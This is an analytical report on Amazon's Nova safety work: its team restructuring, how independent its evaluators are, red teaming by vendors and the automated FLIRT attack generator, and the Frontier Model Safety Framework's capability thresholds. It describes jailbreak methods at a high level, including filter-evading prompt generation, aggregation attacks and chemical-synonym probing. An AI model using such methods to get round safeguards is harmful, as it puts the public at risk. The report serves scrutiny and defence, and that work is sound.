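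Jassy also put Pieter Abbeel in charge of frontier model research within AGI, describing this group as "the team that builds the base model". A base model hasn't yet had the fine-tuning that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Jassy didn't mention responsible AI in the memo and left the rest of the structure for DeSantis to announce. The memo was mainly about senior executives, so the omission isn't strong evidence of anything.

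The safety group kept its name at first. The Nova 2 Lite evaluation, dated 27 January 2026, about six weeks after the change of leadership, still has "Amazon Nova Responsible AI" under the authors' names. The evaluation seems to be the group's latest public paper.

The AGI department then lost more people. David Luan, who led the San Francisco lab, left in February. In July, an Amazon spokesperson said the company was "eliminating some roles within parts of our AGI organization" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). Amazon didn't disclose how many jobs it was eliminating or how many involved safety.

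Laid-off employees said the cuts included teams under the vice presidents for AGI data services and AGI information, with losses concentrated in model customization and post-training, according to *亚马逊AGI团队被曝裁员* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reports by Reuters and CNBC. Most of a model's safety training happens in post-training, the work done after the base stage. The data teams may also have included the annotators who wrote Nova's safety tests. The cuts could therefore have weakened safety work even if nobody with "responsible AI" in their job title left.

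Abbeel's group, now called Frontier Model Research, gained resources instead, and it signed Amazon's launch page for Ergo. In a year, the group went from building the base model, as Jassy had described its role, to being publicly credited with a finished product. A finished product needs post-training and safety tests, which the group must either do itself or get from another part of Amazon.

It isn't clear where the people who tested Nova for severe risks now work. They may still be a separate Nova group, since Amazon continues to sell some Nova models, or they may have joined Frontier Model Research. Some may have left. The Framework covers any frontier model that Amazon develops, and assigns the work to "the team performing the Critical Capability Threshold evaluations" without naming a department. Its rules therefore apply to whoever now does the evaluations, even if they lack the experience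 of the people who tested Premier and Nova 2 Lite.

Amazon released Ergo's weights, so customers can run the model on their own hardware, where Bedrock's filters and AWS's abuse teams can't reach it. For those copies, Amazon has to do nearly all of its safety work before release.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

The name "Amazon Nova Responsible AI" suggests that the evaluators work inside the organization that builds the models, but Amazon doesn't publish their reporting line. Under the Framework, if a model exceeds a threshold, the evaluating team reports this to the senior vice president for the model's developers, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. DeSantis has been the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's model development since December 2025.

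Embedding evaluators with the developers has good practical benefits. The evaluators can test a model while it is still in training, read its full records and switch off filters that hide what it can do. They can also report a weakness directly to the person who can fix it, whereas a separate department's report might arrive after the training run has ended.

Outside evaluators usually depend on what the company gives them. For Nova Premier, Krishna and colleagues sent METR records from simulated research scenarios. METR noticed that Amazon had left its safety filters on during those trials and recommended repeating some with the filters off. An embedded team could run that test without requesting access. But the example also supports the case for separate evaluators, since Amazon's own evaluators already had that access and the published recommendation came from METR.

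The main argument for separating evaluators from the organization that builds the models is that, inside it, they answer to someone who also wants to ship. The pressure to ship may be considerable at Amazon. According to 茄子, DeSantis acknowledged to CNBC in June 2026 that the company's models weren't yet at the frontier on the largest and most demanding tasks, and he hoped to build one of the most capable models on the market.

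This can matter even if nobody fakes a result, because evaluators have a lot of room for interpretation. In several hacking exercises, Premier outlined an attack correctly but didn't finish it. Krishna and colleagues attribute this partly to "design priorities that favor responsible behavior over raw exploitability". A less charitable reader might conclude that Premier lacked the skill to finish, or that its safety training kept the test from measuring its full ability. The second possibility would be a reason to test again before release.

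Amazon already accepts a version of the argument for separation when it comes to computer security. Amazon says in an appendix to the Framework that its engineers have no privileged access to services they don't build or operate, and that some sensitive operations require two people. The Framework has no matching rule for the people who evaluate models. The security rules mainly guard against theft, sabotage and error, while evaluators need protection from pressure to approve a model. But the reasoning is similar, since in both cases a company shouldn't have to rely entirely on each employee's judgement and good intentions.

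Amazon brings in people from outside the model team, but fairly late. A special report to the Chief Security Officer and the lawyers is required only after the evaluators find that a model exceeds a threshold. If they decide that it falls just short, the result goes through the ordinary launch review. The evaluators therefore make the judgement where independence matters most. Outside reviewers check that judgement for weapons and AI research, but they rely largely on material that Amazon supplies.

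I'd separate the two jobs.

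## Red teaming by staff, outside firms and software

In its first technical report, Amazon says static benchmarks show how a model handles a user's "plain" intent, where the prompt openly asks for prohibited content. Amazon uses red teaming to test whether the model still refuses when the user hides that intent.

A model that refuses plainly worded harmful requests can still comply with disguised ones, because these may not resemble the requests it learned to refuse in training. A good benchmark score is therefore decent evidence of how the model responds to people who ask plainly, but weak evidence of how it responds to people who keep trying different wordings.

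Since December 2024, Amazon has divided red teaming among its own staff, outside organizations and software that writes attacks.

### The catalogue of techniques

Amazon's analysts and subject experts started with hand-written adversarial prompts, which are intended to make the model misbehave. They then made variants by changing the language, structure or medium, for instance by moving part of a request from text into a harmless-looking image. Amazon judged each variant on how effectively it produced a response that broke the company's objectives, how likely it was to succeed, and how new the technique was to that version of the model.

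New attack techniques matter because Amazon adds examples resembling past failures to the next round of training. If the model then resists a familiar technique, that mainly shows that the fix worked. A technique the developers haven't seen is a better test of how the model would cope with a real attacker.

By the first launch, Amazon had identified or developed more than 300 red-teaming techniques, which it tried individually and in combination. Three hundred techniques make 44,850 possible pairs, and each pair can be tried in different languages and media. That is too many to test by hand, and Amazon says it automated part of the work.

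### Outside specialists on the first Nova models

Amazon describes the work of four outside organizations on the first models in unusual detail, except for the results.

| Tester | Subject | Design | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveFence | Harmful content and security | More than 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories | None |
| Deloitte | Biology | 30 questions, with follow-up on worrying answers | None |
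| Gomes Group, Carnegie Mellon University | Chemistry | Automated tests on 39 hazardous and 362 common chemicals, plus two manual scenarios | "Consistent accuracy" on hazard labels, with no figure |
| Nemesys Insights | Radiological and nuclear threats | 8 experts, two teams, two scenarios, a six-hour planning cycle | None |

ActiveFence, a content-moderation and AI-safety company with more than 150 specialists, did the broadest work. It used some prompts to try to get the model to produce harmful content on subjects such as extremism and political misinformation, and others to try to manipulate the model or extract sensitive information.

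The Deloitte team, formerly Gryphon Scientific, asked questions that tested whether the model's knowledge and reasoning could help someone develop or use a biological weapon. It rated the answers for scientific accuracy and for their usefulness to someone who wanted to do harm. Both ratings are necessary because a wrong answer could waste an attacker's time, and a correct one might only repeat a textbook. The team then went back to the questions that had first drawn "potentially concerning information". That wording suggests at least one answer worried the experts. Amazon doesn't say how many answers were concerning or what the follow-up found.

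The Gomes Group, a university laboratory that applies AI to chemistry, ran two manual tests of aggregation attacks, in which a user assembles something dangerous through requests that each look harmless. One involved buying chemicals and the other mixing them remotely. The group also ran three automated evaluations on 39 hazardous substances, including controlled drugs and chemical warfare agents.

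The only result in Amazon's account comes from the 362 common chemicals. The group asked the model about the NFPA diamond, a label that rates a substance's hazards for firefighters. It used 1,810 prompts, five per chemical, and found that the model was about equally accurate in single questions and longer conversations. Accuracy is welcome here because the labels help prevent accidents, but the test measured chemical knowledge and has little bearing on whether Nova would help someone make a poison.

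Nemesys, a firm that studies national-security risks from AI, asked its experts to build and refine threat plans for two scenarios. In one, a violent group acquires and uses a radioactive source, and in the other, a group acquires highly enriched uranium and moves it across borders. Using two teams and two scenarios helps separate a team's skill from a task's difficulty. But if each team planned each scenario once, there were only four plans, and one unusually good team could have changed the outcome. After this exercise, Nemesys tested the model's answers and ran uplift studies.

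### How FLIRT writes its own attacks

People are slow at writing attacks, and it is expensive to repeat their work on every new version of a model. Amazon therefore adapted a method that its own researchers had published, FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming). Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *FLIRT*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. People write a few seed prompts that are likely to cause a failure.
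2. A second language model, the "red LM", reads the seeds as examples and writes a new prompt in the same vein.
3. The target model responds, and a classifier judges whether the response is unsafe.
4. If it is unsafe, the new prompt can replace one of the examples, and the loop returns to step 2.

The red LM needs no retraining, because only its list of examples changes. The attacker also needs no access to the target's internal workings.

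The researchers tried several rules for step 4. The simplest treats the examples as a queue, adding each success at the end and dropping the oldest. After a while no human-written seed is left, and the prompts can drift away from their original purpose. A second rule replaces only the most recent example, which keeps the prompts closer to the seeds. The third, called scoring, picks the list X with the highest value of

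Score(X) = λ₁O₁(X) + λ₂O₂(X)

where O₁ measures how unsafe the resulting outputs are, O₂ measures a second goal such as variety, and the λs are weights. If the only goal is unsafe output, this amounts to replacing the weakest example whenever a new prompt beats it. For example, if four examples score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, a new prompt that scores 0.7 takes the place of the last one.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested FLIRT on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and on four versions of it with increasingly strong protections. On average, about 80% of attacks succeeded on the plain model and about 60% on the protected ones. With an earlier method, which learns from its first batch of prompts only once, the success rates were about 30% and 20%. The researchers also ran a smaller test on a text model, GPT-Neo. The table compares the scoring rule with the earlier method on some of these targets.

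| Target | Unsafe outputs, FLIRT | Unique prompts, FLIRT | Unsafe outputs, earlier method | Unique prompts, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 85.2% | 57.1% | 33.6% | 97.8% |
| Medium protection | 90.8% | 30.8% | 23.9% | 98.7% |
| Maximum protection | 41.0% | 88.8% | 14.1% | 98.0% |
| GPT-Neo (text) | 50.9% | 84.8% | 9.9% | 100% |

FLIRT's main drawback is repetition. Against the medium-protection model, fewer than a third of its prompts were unique, so hundreds of successes may have come from a few weaknesses in the model. Giving more weight to variety reduced the repetition but also lowered the success rate.

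In another experiment relevant to Nova's input filter, the researchers rewarded the red LM for writing prompts that a toxicity detector classified as harmless. Against plain Stable Diffusion, the share of toxic prompts fell from 82.7% to 6.7%, and 53.6% of the attacks still worked. A filter that screens only for toxic language would have missed most of these.

FLIRT's loop depends on its classifier. When the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the classifier's verdicts, the success rate was still 77.6%. This suggests that FLIRT can tolerate random mistakes, but the test doesn't cover consistent ones. If a classifier always misjudges a certain kind of harmless output as harmful, FLIRT will count that output as a success and write more prompts like the one that produced it.

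For Nova, Amazon runs the FLIRT loop separately for each of its eight responsible-AI dimensions, using seeds that human evaluators identified. It also uses FLIRT to look for false refusals, though it doesn't describe the set-up. In principle, this needs only different seeds and a different definition of success. The seeds would be harmless prompts that look risky, such as a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and a refusal would count as a success. The judge would have to check both that the prompt is harmless and that the model refused. Without the first check, the loop would soon drift towards harmful prompts, since those are the easiest way to get a refusal.

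Amazon also has university teams build automated attackers. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes a tournament in which five teams' red-teaming bots held long conversations with five other teams' coding assistants and tried to make them misbehave. The assistants were based on a coding model that Amazon had built for the contest, so the results apply to Nova only indirectly.

### Premier and the first published failure rates

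For Nova Premier, Amazon extended its use of FLIRT to more languages and media, and hired Innodata alongside ActiveFence to test for general harms. Deloitte again tested for biological risks, and Nemesys looked at threats to nuclear facilities. The Gomes Group studied chemical synonyms, presumably because a model that refuses a request using a substance's common name might answer the same request using another name. The technical report has no success rates for any of this work.

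Amazon's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier’s safety* gives results from two companies that tested the finished model. One of them, ActiveFence, tried the same adversarial prompts on three models and flagged 12.0% of Nova Premier's responses, compared with 20.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

These figures are much more informative than a count of prompts, because they show that roughly one attack in eight on Premier got a response ActiveFence objected to, and how that compares with competing models. But the post doesn't give the number of prompts ActiveFence used. Premier's lead of 8.6 points over Claude could easily be chance with 100 prompts, but would be well outside the margin of error with 1,000. The prompts also covered Amazon's own eight categories. If ActiveFence judged the answers by Amazon's rules too, Premier had an advantage,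 because Amazon had trained it to follow those rules and the other companies had trained their models to follow different ones.

The second company, PRISM Eval, counted how many increasingly sophisticated attempts its software needed before a model produced harmful content. The company drew on an outside benchmark for its risk categories, which makes the comparison fairer.

| Model | Average attempts needed |
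|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 52 |
| Nova Premier | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 37.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 11.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 9.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.5 |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, an average of 43 attempts would mean a chance of about 2.3% per attempt, and an average of 9.9 would mean about 10%. The real chances must vary, since the attempts get more sophisticated. An attacker with software can make 43 attempts quickly. Amazon introduces the post by saying that Premier "comes out on top" in both evaluations, but the older and less capable Nova Pro did better in this one.

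Both testers had a commercial interest in the relationship. PRISM Eval's chief executive says in Amazon's post that the company wants a "long-term partnership". ActiveFence has since changed its name to Alice, according to a banner on its *Evaluating Foundational Model Safety with Amazon Nova*, and it uses the Premier work to advertise its services. In an earlier version of its case study, the company calls the result a "snapshot of model robustness". Alice's *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment* (2026) says Premier was "safer than its competitor models" but doesn't give the rates. The page is dated 6 October 2026, three weeks after the date AWS gave as Premier's last day.

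The testimonials are also weak evidence. In Amazon's post, an ActiveFence employee says the firm "helped evaluate" Premier's security. Alice attributes a very similar sentence to Rahul Gupta, a responsible-AI manager at Amazon, but in that version the firm "strengthened" Premier's security. The difference matters because evaluating a finished model does not in itself make it safer.

### Nova 2 and Chatterbox's hidden prompts

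For Nova 2, Amazon upgraded its automated red-teaming system so that it could test agents, and adapted it for speech and for Omni's image generation. ActiveFence and Innodata continued their work. Five more companies assessed the safety guardrails: Chatterbox Labs, PRISM, Enkrypt AI, Gray Swan and Aymara. Amazon names these companies in the technical report but does not publish their findings there, and it no longer names Deloitte or the Gomes Group. Separate papers, such as the Nova 2 Lite evaluation by Krishna and colleagues, give scores for severe risks.

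Amazon's work with Chatterbox Labs, now part of the software company Red Hat, is the best documented. *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, describes how Amazon installed Chatterbox's testing software on its own network and ran it on successive versions of the model during training. A joint team studied the results and met every two weeks. The people training Nova received only general findings, such as a description of a jailbreak technique, and nobody at Amazon saw the test prompts.

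This is a good design because it gives the developers early warnings, as an embedded team would, without letting them train the model on the test questions. Improvement on hidden prompts is better evidence of general resistance than improvement on prompts the developers have already seen.

Dupuy and colleagues also write more candidly about red teaming than Amazon usually does. They found that an intermediate version of the model was slightly harder to attack than a later one that was better at software engineering. They attribute such setbacks partly to the training examples that teach a model not to refuse too much. Two late versions had similar average attack success rates but different weak spots, so the average hid changes in how well particular techniques worked. Combining techniques also uncovered attacks that succeeded more often.

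The team also had to keep updating the automated judge, and kept its accuracy above 95%. That may not be enough for a well-defended model. If 2% of attacks succeed and the judge is right 95% of the time on both safe and unsafe answers, the measured success rate would be 6.8%, and most of the answers it flagged would be safe. People have to check the flagged answers before anyone relies on a rate that low.

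Two of the four authors worked for Amazon and two for Chatterbox, so both sides had a reason to present the project as a success. They say that the improvement on Amazon's separate internal tests can't all be due to Chatterbox. Their companion paper, *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, is unfinished. Several sentences are incomplete, and where the paper should show that a model can resist one technique but not another, someone has left a note asking whether there is a data point for this.

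In November 2025, Amazon also started an invitation-only bug bounty for Nova, with rewards of $200 to $25,000. It covers, among other things, jailbreaks with security consequences and cases where the model helps with weapons. An older public program had already produced more than 30 confirmed findings in Amazon's AI applications and paid researchers over $55,000. The number of findings is more useful than a count of prompts because it measures actual problems, which Amazon says it addressed.

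### From effort to safety

ActiveFence's 9,700 prompts are evidence of effort, but Amazon's paragraph about them doesn't include how many the first Nova models failed. The failure rate could have been 0.1% (about ten prompts) or 10% (970 prompts).

The count would be useful if Amazon also published the number of failures. When a model passes all N tests, and the tests are a random sample of the attacks that matter, the true failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. That limit is 0.03% for 9,700 prompts and 10% for Deloitte's 30 questions. Red teamers don't choose prompts at random, so these limits are optimistic, but they still show that a large test can support a much stronger claim than a small one.

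A failure rate alone would not show how safe a model is, because it also depends on the attacker. In the FLIRT experiments, the same copy of Stable Diffusion failed 33.6% of the time against one method and 85.2% against another. A low rate might mean that the red team wasn't very good. A catalogue of 300 techniques makes that less likely, but its length could also mean that the testers kept finding techniques that worked.

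Claims about speed have the same problem as counts. Berger (2025) writes in *How Alice Helps Amazon Build Safer Models*, a post on the vendor's blog, that the vendor's work cut red teaming from weeks to hours. Faster testing lets Amazon check more versions of a model, but a quick test can also be shallow. The post has no figures on what the testers found.

Amazon could fairly reply that red teaming is meant to find problems rather than grade models. In its Hiroshima report, Amazon values its network of red teamers for early insight into emerging dangerous capabilities. A success rate measured during development would describe a model that Amazon was about to change, so publishing it could mislead customers. These are good reasons to run another test on the finished model with prompts the developers haven't used, roughly as ActiveFence and PRISM Eval did for Premier.

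The red teaming makes it unlikely that Amazon released Nova without looking for obvious weaknesses, and each failure Amazon fixed probably made the model somewhat safer. But customers can't use the red teaming to judge how often the released model fails.

### Whether publishing failures helps attackers

If Amazon published its successful attacks, it could endanger other companies' customers as well as its own, because attackers could read them and a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Mehrabi and colleagues found that 54.7% of the prompts that had succeeded against plain Stable Diffusion also worked on the most protected version. Of the prompts that had succeeded against the second most protected version, 99.4% worked on the plain one.

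This is a strong argument for keeping prompts and detailed techniques private, especially in biology and chemistry, but a much weaker one for withholding rates. Someone who learns that a model gave worrying answers to two of 30 biology questions still doesn't know which questions they were or what the model answered. Publishing the rate might draw attention to a weak model, but Amazon could fix the problem first and then publish the rates from before and after the fix.

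Amazon doesn't seem to consider every disclosure too dangerous. It published Premier's 12.0% flag rate, and its researchers released the code for FLIRT, a tool for producing attacks, after acknowledging that malicious people could use it and concluding that the benefits outweighed that risk.

The stronger objection to publishing failure rates is that companies would compete on them. A developer can lower its rate by hiring a lenient red team or choosing easy prompts, and a developer that tests rigorously will look worse. Rates are most useful when an outside tester chooses the prompts, tries them on several companies' models and publishes the number of prompts along with the failures.

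## The capability thresholds and the decision to release

The Frontier Model Safety Framework is Amazon's rule for what to do if its staff learn from red teaming that a model poses the most severe dangers. Amazon published it in February 2025, around the time of an AI summit in Paris.

The Framework follows from a promise Amazon made the year before. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Amazon and fifteen other companies agreed to publish how they would test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR has a stake in the subject, since it introduced the idea in 2023 and gave Amazon feedback on the Framework.

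The Framework is narrower than the eight responsible-AI dimensions. It covers only three areas in which Amazon thinks a model could cause severe harm to the public. It is also stricter, because if tests show that a model has reached a "Critical Capability Threshold", Amazon won't deploy it publicly without "appropriate risk mitigation measures".

The thresholds also concern what a model can do, while most tests for the eight dimensions concern how it behaves. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents behaves well, but it could still cross the weapons threshold if it would give expert instructions to someone who got past its refusals.

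### The three thresholds

| Area | Who gets help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | "a non-subject matter expert" | "expert-level, interactive instruction" that enables the person to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" | "other publicly available research or tools" |
| Offensive cyber operations | "a moderately skilled actor", for example someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of the field | The person can "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate the development and exploitation of them | "other publicly available research or tools" |
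| Automated AI research and development | Nobody, because the model replaces the researchers | "fully automating the research, development, and deployment of frontier models", if those models would be severely dangerous | No comparison |

For weapons and cyberattacks, the model has to provide "material uplift", meaning that people do materially better with it than with what is already public. For a task that people either complete or don't, uplift is the difference between two success rates:

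uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

Amazon doesn't say how large the difference has to be.

Whether a model crosses this threshold can depend on a single word. Suppose 1% of untrained people could complete every step towards a weapon using public sources, and 10% could do so with a model's help. Most people would call that tenfold increase material, but a plan that fails nine times out of ten isn't reliable, so the model stays below the threshold. If Amazon deleted "reliably", the same model would probably cross it. The word "deploy" also narrows the threshold, since it excludes a model that helped someone make an agent but not spread it.

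Amazon's threshold excludes help to experts because of the actor it specifies. A model that helped a trained virologist design a more dangerous pathogen, but was too technical for anyone else to use, would not reach it. In the versions that METR surveyed, OpenAI has a higher level for helping experts create highly dangerous new threats, and Anthropic has one for substantially helping state weapons programs.

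The choice of comparison may matter most. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, but other companies' AI models are publicly available too. If 5% of people succeed with a search engine, 30% with the best model they can download for free, and 35% with a new Amazon model, the uplift is 30 points over search but only 5 over the free model.

A fixed baseline is better for a safety threshold than one that counts the free model, because it measures the total danger. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and so does Google DeepMind, which compares with a world without generative AI. Counting the free model is defensible, since withholding Amazon's model prevents little harm if an attacker can already download the free one. But every developer can make the same argument. Five releases in a row could each add 5 points, taking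 the success rate from 5% to 30%, without any company's model providing much uplift over the one before.

The AI research threshold is the hardest to reach because it requires research to be "fully" automated. If a model did 90% of the work of building new models in almost no time, and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go up to ten times as fast (1/(1 − 0.9)) but still wouldn't be fully automated. Amazon says it worries that automation could accelerate the development of models that pose severe risks, and this acceleration could be well under way before the threshold applies.

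### How the wording shifts in the Nova 2 Lite report

In the cyber section of their report on Nova 2 Lite, Krishna and colleagues first say a model crosses the threshold if it helps "a non-expert" find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities, going further than public tools and research allow. By the end of the section, they refer instead to "moderately skilled actors", as the Framework does.

The less a person knows, the more help the model has to provide. A standard based on beginners is therefore harder for a model to reach, and would let more capable models through. An invented trial shows the difference:

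| Group | Success with public tools | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates in computer security | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Beginners | 0% | 2% | 2 points |

Amazon would probably have to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold if it recruited the undergraduates, but the model would pass easily with the beginners. The term "non-expert" is vague enough to cover both groups.

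The rest of the paraphrase, however, makes the threshold easier to reach. The Framework requires that the vulnerabilities be new and that the person be able to automate the attack. The paraphrase requires neither, so a model could reach the threshold by helping someone exploit a known flaw by hand. Whether the paraphrase is stricter than the Framework overall therefore depends on the model.

This was probably loose drafting, and I see no sign that it changed the verdict. Krishna and colleagues use the right actor when they state their conclusion. But they don't describe the people in the "human baseline" they compare the model with, so readers can't check what level of skill the testers had in mind.

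More worryingly, their weapons section departs from the Framework's wording. The Framework refers to "a CBRN weapon", so enough help with any one of the four kinds should cross the threshold. Krishna and colleagues instead report that Nova 2 Lite remained below the "overall CBRN threshold", which the Framework doesn't contain. The study behind this conclusion found meaningful uplift in planning radiological attacks. If the evaluators averaged across the four kinds, low results for three could hide a high one for the fourth. The radiological result may have been below the threshold on its own, because a better plan isn't a working weapon, but the report says so explicitly only for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

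### From the tests to the decision

Amazon starts with a maximal capability evaluation, which is meant to find the most a model can do in a dangerous area. This generally means testing the model as a determined attacker would use it, with good tools, no filters and many attempts.

The result of a capability test can depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. A model that solves a hacking exercise 10% of the time has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). The 88% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can see immediately whether an exploit has worked, but the 10% matters more for someone making a toxin, who can't risk 19 failures.

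The Framework doesn't specify how hard the testers have to try. For Nova 2 Lite, Amazon gave METR information to help it rule out "severe under-elicitation", where weak testing misses much of what a model can do.

Amazon says one evaluation usually isn't enough, and it combines automated benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies. Uplift studies match the wording of the weapons and cyber thresholds most closely, because they compare a group that has access to the model with one that doesn't.

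Small uplift studies can easily miss a real effect. With 20 people in each group and success rates of 10% and 30%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 24 points, so the whole 20-point gain could be due to chance. With 200 people in each group, the margin falls to about 8 points. Uplift studies also can't settle whether a model meets the AI research threshold, which concerns a model that replaces people.

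When evaluators find that a model has crossed a threshold, they report it to the senior vice president, the Chief Security Officer and the lawyers. Amazon then has to apply safety measures, which stop users from drawing out the dangerous capability, and security measures, which stop people from stealing the model's weights or disabling its protections.

The safety measures in the Framework are mostly ones already used for Nova: training data review, alignment training, input and output filters, resistance to malicious fine-tuning, and incident response procedures. The security measures include encrypting the model and requiring engineers to use hardware keys. Amazon presents all of this as current practice, so it isn't clear what would change when a model crossed a threshold. Amazon says it is developing more advanced security for that stage but doesn't describe it. Anthropic's policy, by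 contrast, pairs each threshold with a required standard of protection.

The safeguards evaluation comes next and tests whether the protections work. Amazon's example of adequate protection is "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". The word "reliable" raises the same problem here as "reliably" does in the weapons threshold. If a jailbreak works once in 40 attempts and software makes the attempts, an attacker may succeed within minutes. Amazon could call that elicitation unreliable even though the protection would be poor.

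The Framework's governance rules require both evaluations for all frontier models before deployment, including those below every threshold. Krishna and colleagues describe Nova 2 Lite's filters and refusals but don't identify any of their tests as the safeguards evaluation.

Senior leaders approve the planned protections and how Amazon will measure them, then review the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision". If the protections are inadequate, Amazon won't deploy the model until it has added better ones, so crossing a threshold delays a release but doesn't rule it out. The Framework doesn't say which leaders decide, whether they all have to agree, or whether the Chief Security Officer can block a release, and it gives Amazon's board no role.

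This procedure works best when Amazon keeps control of the model after release. Once people download an open-weights model such as Ergo, Amazon can't apply its filters to their copies or take them back. Guarding the weights against theft is also pointless when anyone can download them, and users could try to remove any protections trained into the model. A threshold should therefore come close to a ban on release for open-weights models, but the Framework has no separate rule for them. It also doesn't define "frontier model", but Amazon uses the word "frontier" for Ergo in its launch post, so it's hard to argue that the Framework doesn't apply.

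### What the Framework leaves open

The thresholds have no numerical cut-offs. This is common, and METR names only xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Numerical cut-offs have drawbacks, because a benchmark score is a poor measure of the ability to build a weapon and a developer can tune a model to stay just under a limit. But without them, people who want to release a model can decide what counts as "material" after seeing the results. Amazon could keep the thresholds non-numerical and still define how large a difference counts as material before each uplift study begins.

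METR's survey allows a rough comparison with Amazon's main competitors:

| Company and version surveyed | Severe risks covered | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, original version | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, automated AI research | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes |
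| Anthropic, version 2.2 | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, autonomous AI research | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Yes | Yes |

The clearest difference, shown in the last column, is that Amazon promises to withhold a dangerous model from the public but doesn't promise to stop training it. The Seoul commitments went further, because companies agreed that, in extreme cases, they wouldn't develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

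The same gap affects internal use, because the Framework bans only public deployment and Amazon's staff could use a model for months before its release. This is a particular weakness for automated AI research, since a developer could use a model with that capability to build its successor without releasing either. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level, whether or not it plans to release them. For Nova 2 Lite, Amazon gave METR an upper limit on the delay between internal use and public deployment. METR says this increased its confidence in the result, but the published statement doesn't give the limit.

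Amazon has no threshold for loss of control, where a model deceives its developers or acts against their instructions. Controllability is one of the eight dimensions, but no particular result on it blocks a release. Among the three competitors, only Google DeepMind lists misalignment as a separate risk in the surveyed versions, so Amazon's omission isn't unusual.

The Framework doesn't require an outside audit. The reviews by METR and Nemesys, which Krishna and colleagues call "independent auditors", are useful, but Amazon chose to arrange them and could leave them out next time without breaking its policy.

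Other companies' frameworks have some of the same faults. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks. But it finds that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. The index urges Anthropic to reverse changes in version 3.0 of its policy. METR surveyed an earlier version, so Anthropic's row in the table may be out of date.

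### Revisions and the White House accord

Amazon promised to revisit the Framework "at least annually" and to update it as necessary. In January 2026, Krishna and colleagues still cited the February 2025 text, and Amazon doesn't seem to have published a revised version since. Amazon may have reviewed the text and left it unchanged, so this doesn't prove that it broke the promise. But leaving it unchanged would have been a questionable decision, because since February 2025 Amazon has released models that reason before answering, reorganized the department that builds them and published a model's weights.

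California's SB 53 may also require Amazon to have a framework. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law defines a frontier model as one that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Amazon easily meets the revenue test, but outsiders can't readily tell whether any of its models meets the computing test.

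Amazon has not joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Framework is weak on audits and board oversight. Microsoft didn't sign either, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’* (2026). Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, did attend the lunch where the companies agreed to the accord. Less than two weeks earlier, Amazon had called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards, according to *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (Reuters, 2026).

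The accord has no penalties and originally had no timeline. In December, the White House said the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would hire outside auditors by the 31st, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The deadline doesn't apply to Amazon, which can still choose its own reviewers and decide what to show them.

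## What the tests of Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite found

Amazon has published evaluations of two Nova models under the Framework, first Premier and later Nova 2 Lite. Krishna and colleagues judged both to be below all three thresholds and safe to release. The published results support that verdict much better for some dangers than others. Neither model came close to automating AI research. But Premier answered most of the biology questions that outside experts thought it should refuse, and in a large trial, Nova 2 Lite helped people plan radiological attacks.

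### Knowledge of biology and chemistry

Both evaluations begin with benchmarks. For weapons, Amazon tested the models' hazardous knowledge and their ability to work out what is wrong with a laboratory experiment.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Nova Pro | Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Answer 1,273 multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for weapons | 82% | 84% | About 82% |
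| WMDP, chemistry | Answer 408 questions of the same kind | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Choose the right fix for a faulty lab procedure (108 questions) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | Find the mistake in a lab protocol without a list of options (800 samples) | 10–11% | 23% | 24% |
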